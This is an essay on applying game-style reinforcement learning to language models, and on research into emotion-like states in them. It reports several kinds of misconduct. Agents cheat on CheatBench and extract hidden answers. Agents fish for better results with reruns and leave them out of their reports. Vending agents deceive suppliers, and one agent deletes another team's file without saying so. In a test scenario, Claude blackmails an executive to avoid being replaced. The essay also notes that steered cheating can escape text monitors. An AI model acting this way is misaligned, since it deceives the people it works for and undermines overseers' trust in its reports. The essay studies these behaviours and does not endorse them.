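DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics in 2024. It wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. This makes proving a theorem much like playing a closed game. The theorem is the starting position, each step that Lean accepts is a legal move, and the program wins when nothing remains to prove. Unlike in Go, though, there is no opponent, and the possible moves are endless.

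AlphaProof used a tree search guided by a network that proposed next steps and estimated how much of the proof remained. It trained by trying to prove or disprove tens of millions of statements in Lean, a formal proof language, which a language model had translated from about a million problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A companion program solved a fourth, bringing their combined score to silver-medal level. But people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them.

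A year later, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level working in ordinary English. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits systems trained by reinforcement learning with later resolving a famous open problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved in Lean in November 2026 using Anthropic's model Claude.

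These results are strong evidence against the view that winning at Go is irrelevant to harder intellectual work. Only the route to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was open-ended. Nobody could give the systems a list of promising moves, but mathematicians had chosen the goal long before, and there was a definite test of whether a proof reached it.

### What remains of the AlphaZero recipe

The leading companies keep most details of their training secret. One of the clearest public accounts dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. The method is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each problem, it works like this:

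1. The model writes several attempts.
2. A program checks each final answer, for example by running code against a set of tests, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Training makes the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. MuZero also lacked successes to learn from in Montezuma's Revenge, where it never earned a point.

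R1's training had no separate value function. The group average roughly estimates how well the model does on the whole problem, but it can't show which step of an attempt went wrong. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that value functions "don't play a very prominent role" in current practice. Patel, recalling DeepSeek's paper, suggested that this is because there are so many possible lines of thought that it is hard to predict whether a half-finished attempt will succeed. Sutskever thought this reasoning showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and he expected value functions to come back.

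DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search and had little success, partly because a piece of text can continue in far more ways than a board game. R1 instead generates one long text in which it tries an approach, detects a problem and starts again. This partly replaces a search, but R1 has no equivalent of AlphaZero's exact record of how often it has tried each move and how well the move did.

Language models also learn by practice, as self-play programs do, but without an opponent. A program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so the task gets harder as the program improves. A language model instead needs someone to supply problems of the right difficulty. According to Sutskever, all the AI companies have teams whose only job is to produce new training tasks.

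The main thing that carried over from games was a great deal of practice with a reliable score. Language models also start by learning from human writing, so the mathematics results, like the original AlphaGo's wins, are less clear evidence of competence without emotion than AlphaGo Zero's victories.

### Longer tasks and harder judgements

The nonprofit METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

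Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most jobs. The model has even odds of success on a 27-hour task. If halving the length of a task doubles the odds, they would be 2 to 1 at 13.5 hours and 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, at just under 7 hours. A manager who needed an 80 per cent success rate could then trust the model with less than a day's work.

The trend is also more reliable than the figure for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could become 12 or 62 hours.

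METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, adds that the newest models' test designs were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

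There is a similar gap in workplace tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two led its index of AI capabilities. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam put the estimated horizons at 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The tasks differ, so the ratios are rough, but measurement error of the size ErnestScribbler found couldn't explain a gap that large.

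### Rediscovering an invention

Research is a stricter test, because a researcher has to come up with an idea as well as carry it out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper about that invention. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

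Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, and Fable's did not improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the gain, but it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied older techniques.

Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If such runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. Fable wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). Fable's final report barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

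Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the technique from memory without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 started to do the same but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the paper even when given its text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents, models that can act (for instance by running programs) as well as write answers, worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

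### Running a business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with complaints. Its score is its bank balance at the end. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. Three newer models followed in September 2026: GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5 made.

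Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three newer models deceived their suppliers. Opus invented price histories to get better terms, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. The deception didn't lower their scores, because the benchmark counts only money.

Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, although it is one of the strongest public models on other tests. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how the model kept returning in its reasoning to the idea that it was sitting an exam. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's complaint as a test question. The suspicion was partly justified, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and ones that go bankrupt. But the model ordered too little to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

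Real customers are harder to win than simulated ones. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money over 77 hours. Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, so the result is stronger evidence of how hard it is to choose a measure than of the models' ability.

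### Satisfying the measure and missing the aim

In chess, the measure of success is the same as the aim. A chess program such as AlphaZero can reach checkmate only by playing legal moves, so it can't get its reward without winning. An agent with a computer can get a good score without doing the task it was given, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

Phan and colleagues built a test of cheating called CheatBench. Each task makes clear that the agent should do the work itself, but includes a clue to a way of avoiding it. In the board-game tasks, the agent has to win a game of chess or Go against another model from a favourable position. A file on the computer reveals how to reach a game engine, and using the engine counts as cheating.

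| Model | Cheated in board games | Average over all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

(One of the ten categories measures flattery on a different scale, so the averages are not quite cheating rates.)

Some of what looks like cheating depends on how the task is worded. An earlier chess test by another researcher asked agents to beat the "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which might reasonably suggest using an engine. When Phan and colleagues asked agents to show their ability against other players instead, cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" to a task usually reduced cheating too, but didn't eliminate it.

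A misunderstanding can't explain every case. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skill. After seven rejected designs, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next action.

Reinforcement learning can teach this behaviour whenever cheating pays. Suppose honest work on a hard problem succeeds 20 per cent of the time, while a cheat always passes unless someone catches it. A pass earns 1, an honest failure earns 0 and a cheat that gets caught earns −1. If the checker catches a fraction *d* of cheats, cheating earns on average

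(1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*

Cheating earns a higher average reward than the 0.20 from honest work unless the checker catches over 40 per cent of cheats. Harder tasks need better checking, and for a problem that honest work solves only 2 per cent of the time, the checker has to catch 49 per cent.

Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts.

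The newest models cheat much less in at least one set of tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

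*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario that doesn't involve a hidden answer, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent freed the space by deleting a large file that another team was still using, which nobody would have wanted, and finished without reporting the deletion.

A rate of 0.8 per cent suggests that training can have at least some of the effect that Robert Frank attributed to guilt, though perhaps only in situations like those in the test. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they planted.

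### Why the gaps remain

Sutskever blames weak generalisation. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. He thinks companies may make the problem worse by designing training tasks to resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

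Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover mathematics and programming, but not on a fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program can score WeirdML as easily as the others, so a lack of checkable answers doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI suspected that companies hadn't trained models for such conditions, but it had too little data to be sure.

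The other obvious explanation is that training lacks a reward signal for the work that models do badly. Nobody has a program that can check whether a research question is worth asking, and it may take years to find out whether a business decision was right. Even where a score exists, practice can require too much computation. Epoch's research task had a clear score, but eight attempts at each of a hundred such tasks would take 2.4 million hours of processor time.

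Or models may lack the kind of control that emotion gives people. Sutskever describes a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second and, when told about the second, brings back the first. A person would get frustrated and try something else. Opus 5's behaviour with the colleague's file also looks like that of the patients in the Iowa Gambling Task who knew which decks were bad and kept choosing from them. But the likeness may be superficial, since Opus could have opened the file simply because training had rewarded it for getting work accepted. Fable 5.2's trouble with the vending machine doesn't fit this explanation, because it reacted to too many things rather than too few. More emotion also wouldn't necessarily improve control, since Anthropic has linked a representation of desperation inside one of its models to more cheating.

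If the problem is a missing reward signal, a good automatic grader for some neglected kind of work should lead to rapid progress on it. If the problem is weak generalisation, that progress should not extend beyond the new training tasks. The evidence so far fits a combination of the two explanations fairly well.

A lack of control should show up in long tasks made of steps that the model can do separately. Suppose it gets each of 20 steps right 95 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and it can't correct them, it should finish the task 0.95²⁰ = 36 per cent of the time. Those errors alone would explain a rate near 36 per cent, but a rate of 5 per cent would suggest that the model loses track of its goal or doesn't know when to change course, as happened to Elliot with his documents. Researchers could then add an emotion-like signal that interrupts the model when things go badly,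 and compare it with a timer that makes the model review its progress every hour. If the timer helped just as much, there would be little reason to credit the signal's resemblance to emotion for the improvement.

Meanwhile, the gaps are shrinking. Owen and Bye say recent models do far better at their research task than models of a year ago would have, and METR's staff see progress even in the design of tests. As far as the public record shows, no company made these gains by deliberately adding emotion. This is evidence against the idea that engineers must build emotion in before a machine can do open-ended work, though it doesn't rule out that models have picked up something like emotion from the human writing they learned from.

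## Emotion-like states in language-model agents

Language models first learn from human writing by predicting the next word. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents people's emotions makes better predictions. Representing emotions would not have helped AlphaZero win games. The language-model agents now doing open-ended work may therefore not be emotionless optimisers like the game programs, even though their developers didn't set out to give them emotions.

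Companies then train the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant, but they can't specify how the character should behave in every situation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people, including how they react emotionally. They looked for signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They use the term *functional emotions* for behaviour that resembles an emotional person's and is partly caused by the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. The term doesn't imply that Claude feels anything.

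### Finding emotion vectors

As a model reads, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers. The researchers looked for the pattern in these numbers that went with each emotion:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "desperate".
2. For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all, in which a character had that emotion. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms.
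3. They fed the stories back into Claude and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the average for all the emotions.
5. They removed patterns that also accounted for much of the variation in emotionally neutral text.

The result is an *emotion vector*. If one of the numbers averages 0.8 in the "desperate" stories and 0.3 across all the emotions, the corresponding entry in the "desperate" vector is 0.5 before the last step.

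Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the vectors differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, as people's ratings of emotions do. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows that this kind of evidence is weaker than it seems. He used static word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near one another, and averaged them over similar stories about 12 emotions. This method identified the right emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing. A story about desperation uses words that often appear near "desperate", even if it never uses that word.

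Vocabulary can't easily explain the results of another test by Sofroniew and colleagues. They gave Claude a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. In another version, a cheerful user had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, no longer felt pain and wanted help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, but only in Claude's later layers, which combine the number with the words around it. The vector responded to the danger even though the user was happy. Barenholtz accepts that his averages can't reproduce a test like this.

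### Preferences among 64 activities

A functional emotion also has to change what a system does. Sofroniew and colleagues first tested this on Claude's preferences. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are commonly used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

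Claude tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to reject those that activated "hostile" (−0.74). To find out whether the vectors influenced the choices, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

steered activations = activations + *s* × *L* × **v**

Here **v** is the emotion vector scaled to a length of 1, *L* is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and *s* is the strength, which was 0.5 in this test. The researchers steered Claude while it read half of the activities, but not while it read the other half.

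Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the standard Elo formula, if Claude had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile" steering. Claude stated these preferences without having to carry out any activity, so the result might not extend to what it does as an agent.

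### Desperation, cheating and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the study, describes coding tasks that had no honest solution. In one, Claude had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first program was correct but too slow. Claude then realised that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on lists in general. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed.

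Steering showed that the link was causal. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more often on tasks of this kind, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

The researchers found the same pattern in a test of blackmail. Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. When the researchers subtracted "calm", one response read, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

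Other vectors had more complicated effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, so the "nervous" vector seems to have restrained Claude, much as a somatic marker is supposed to restrain a person.

When the researchers made Claude less calm, its cheating was obvious from its writing, which included outbursts in capital letters and the question "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A supervisor looking for signs of distress in the text would have missed those cases. Anthropic suggests monitoring the emotion vectors as an early warning.

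The same state can also accompany sensible behaviour. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust points to a long coding session in which the "desperate" vector became active as Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. Claude then reasoned that it needed to be efficient and went on with the remaining tasks. Rust thinks the vector guided Claude towards a good outcome. That is plausible, but this case shows only a correlation. The steering results give much stronger evidence that desperation can do harm.

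### Reactions without a lasting mood

The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current passage or the next one. When Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions and may return to representing Claude's own at the end. Sofroniew and colleagues found that, in short conversations, vector activity just before Claude's reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

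Researchers found no constantly active pattern that recorded how Claude was doing. A person carries a bad mood from one activity to the next, whereas Claude can look back at earlier text and react to it again. In a long task, a record of repeated failures might therefore have some of the effects of a mood until it drops out of the text Claude can see.

### Steering other models

*Gemotions*, an independent replication, applied Anthropic's method to Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. It reports that the main difference among the 171 vectors was again how pleasant the emotions were. The second difference separated spiteful and stubborn states from peaceful ones, and matched intensity less closely than it did in Claude.

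The replication provides much weaker evidence about behaviour. Gemma chose blackmail in 86 per cent of runs without steering, 82 per cent with "calm" added, 89 per cent with "desperate" added and 91 per cent with "calm" subtracted. Anthropic's results would predict this order, but each figure comes from only 100 runs. Even a gap as wide as the one between 82 and 91 per cent would arise about 6 per cent of the time if steering had no effect.

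Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered 23 small models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, using scenarios drawn partly from Diplomacy. They measured how far each choice moved as a share of the possible range. If a player can offer between 0 and 10 coins, a change from 5 to 7 is a shift of 20 per cent. They also measured the net shift in the direction expected from research on people, such as less cooperation after anger.

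As a control, they added vectors that pointed in random directions. When the models reasoned step by step, their results average out as follows:

| | Emotion vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in choices | 26% | 26% |
| Net shift in the human direction | 3% | 0.3% |

Most of the shift therefore came from the disturbance itself rather than from emotion, though the emotion vectors added a small shift in the human direction. In 18 of the 23 models, step-by-step reasoning made the shifts larger, perhaps because an early disturbance had more chances to affect later steps. Random disturbance can't easily explain the results with Claude, where "desperate" and "calm" moved the cheating rate in opposite directions.

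Emotion vectors can apparently help as well. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) adjusted the pleasantness, intensity and sense of control in the emotional state of the model Qwen3-8B. They report that some states improved both its performance and its safety, though stronger states weren't always better. In agents, the effects built up over a series of decisions. This would give engineers a reason to adjust such states instead of removing them.

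### Panic and frustration

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, describes something like panic in Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played the video game Pokémon Blue. When the creatures on its team were low on health or on the points they need to use their moves, the model's written thoughts kept returning to the need to heal the team or escape. Its reasoning seemed to get worse, and for long stretches it forgot to use a tool for finding routes. This happened often enough that people watching the game online learned to recognise it.

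Deep Blue's "panic time" gave it longer to think when its position got worse, whereas Gemini seems to have reasoned less well when it panicked. But nobody compared Gemini with and without the panic in the same situation, and playing well is harder anyway with a weak team in the middle of a dungeon. Gemini also reread its own recent thoughts, so repeated alarms may have crowded out other plans, as any repeated sentence might. Researchers could separate these explanations by restarting the game from one saved position, once with the alarmed thoughts and once with a calm summary of the same facts.

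Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, produced similar breakdowns under controlled conditions. They gave models number puzzles, many of them impossible, and repeatedly told the models their answers were wrong. One Gemma reply ended with "IM BREAKING DOWN" and a long row of sad faces. Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. After seven rejections, over 70 per cent of conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an earlier model, had reached a score of at least 5. The rate was below 1 per cent for every other model tested outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

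Soligo and colleagues traced the difference to the training that turns a model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma and two rival models showed similar amounts of frustration. The training increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The models' capacity for such reactions probably came from human writing, but assistant training strongly affected how often the reactions appeared.

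They then briefly trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to prefer the calm reply to the frustrated one. The share of high-frustration replies fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotion. Anthropic has warned that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide the emotion. But measurements of Gemma's activations suggested that the internal signs of negative emotion had weakened too.

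The tested abilities therefore did not require frustration at this level. But most such tests are short, and frustration is supposed to help someone who has spent hours on an approach that isn't working. Milder emotion may also have remained. Emotional wording alone can interfere with short problems. In *TEMPER* (2026), models solved mathematics problems less accurately when researchers rewrote the problems in emotional language.

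### Stakes, character and feeling

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that emotion concepts affect what language models do, but argues that they don't amount to a character. In Zare's view, a character would need something at stake for the system itself, a continuous history in which emotional episodes accumulate, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. For example, a language model can write a grateful message without acquiring any lasting sense of obligation.

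Zare argues that a later sentence can contradict a statement that a robot's battery is empty, but a battery that is actually empty stops the robot regardless. She proposes giving an agent a budget that really runs out and testing whether this changes its planning in ways that describing a shrinking budget doesn't. Claude's response to running low on tokens would be a natural place to start.

The steering results remain just as important despite her objection, because a brief state can still cause an agent to cheat. Her objection matters more for the social functions of emotion. Robert Frank thought that anger and guilt make threats and promises credible, and a state that ends with the current passage can't do that unless something else preserves it.

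None of these experiments settles whether the models feel anything. Rust concludes that something like emotion can exist without feelings, because there is no evidence that Claude has them. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since a lack of evidence for feelings doesn't show that they are absent. Claude's descriptions of its feelings are little help, because it learned from people who described theirs. Steering doesn't help either, since it would change behaviour in the same way whether or not Claude felt the state.

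### The missing experiment

These studies show that emotion-like states can influence performance, sometimes for the worse, but not that competent work depends on them. Zare points out that a model could learn the relations among fear, anger and shame from human text without having an emotional life. The states might then be a by-product of learning to write, and a model might work just as well without them.

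The direct test would be to remove or flatten the emotion-like states and measure performance on long tasks. No such experiment appears to have been published, but Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tried removal on a much simpler task. They subtracted the part of a model's activations that lay along eight emotion directions. If the activations were (3, 4) and the only emotion direction ran along the first axis, this would leave (0, 4).

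Removing the directions for emotion-like states made two small models worse at telling positive tweets from negative ones. Their accuracy fell by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than it did when random directions were removed, with a similar change to the activations. On sentences from film reviews, the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Judging the tone of a tweet requires some knowledge of emotion, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model needs these states to write software.

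A test on long tasks could compare an unaltered agent with three altered ones: one with its emotion directions removed, one with its activity along those directions held at the usual average, and one with random directions of similar size removed. Some of the tasks, such as repairing a program, should not require understanding anyone's emotions. Otherwise, a drop in performance might show only that the agent could no longer understand an angry customer.

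The researchers would also have to count cheating as failure. Suppose an agent solves 40 per cent of its tasks honestly and passes another 10 per cent by cheating. If flattening the "desperate" state cuts cheating to 2 per cent of tasks, the agent's pass rate falls from 50 to 42 per cent, even though it still solves 40 per cent honestly.

Such a test would need nearly 1,600 runs of each version of the agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 per cent, and each run might involve a task that takes a person a day or more. The expense may be one reason to start with shorter tasks in which an agent has to abandon a failing approach.

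If removing the emotion directions did no more harm than removing random ones, the agent probably wouldn't need them for those tasks. Greater harm would be harder to interpret, because a model that developed with emotion concepts may have come to rely on them for other things, just as the injuries of Damasio's patients affected more than emotion. To find out whether competence requires them at all, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text with very little emotion in it, such as software and mathematical proofs, and see how much open-ended work it could learn to do.
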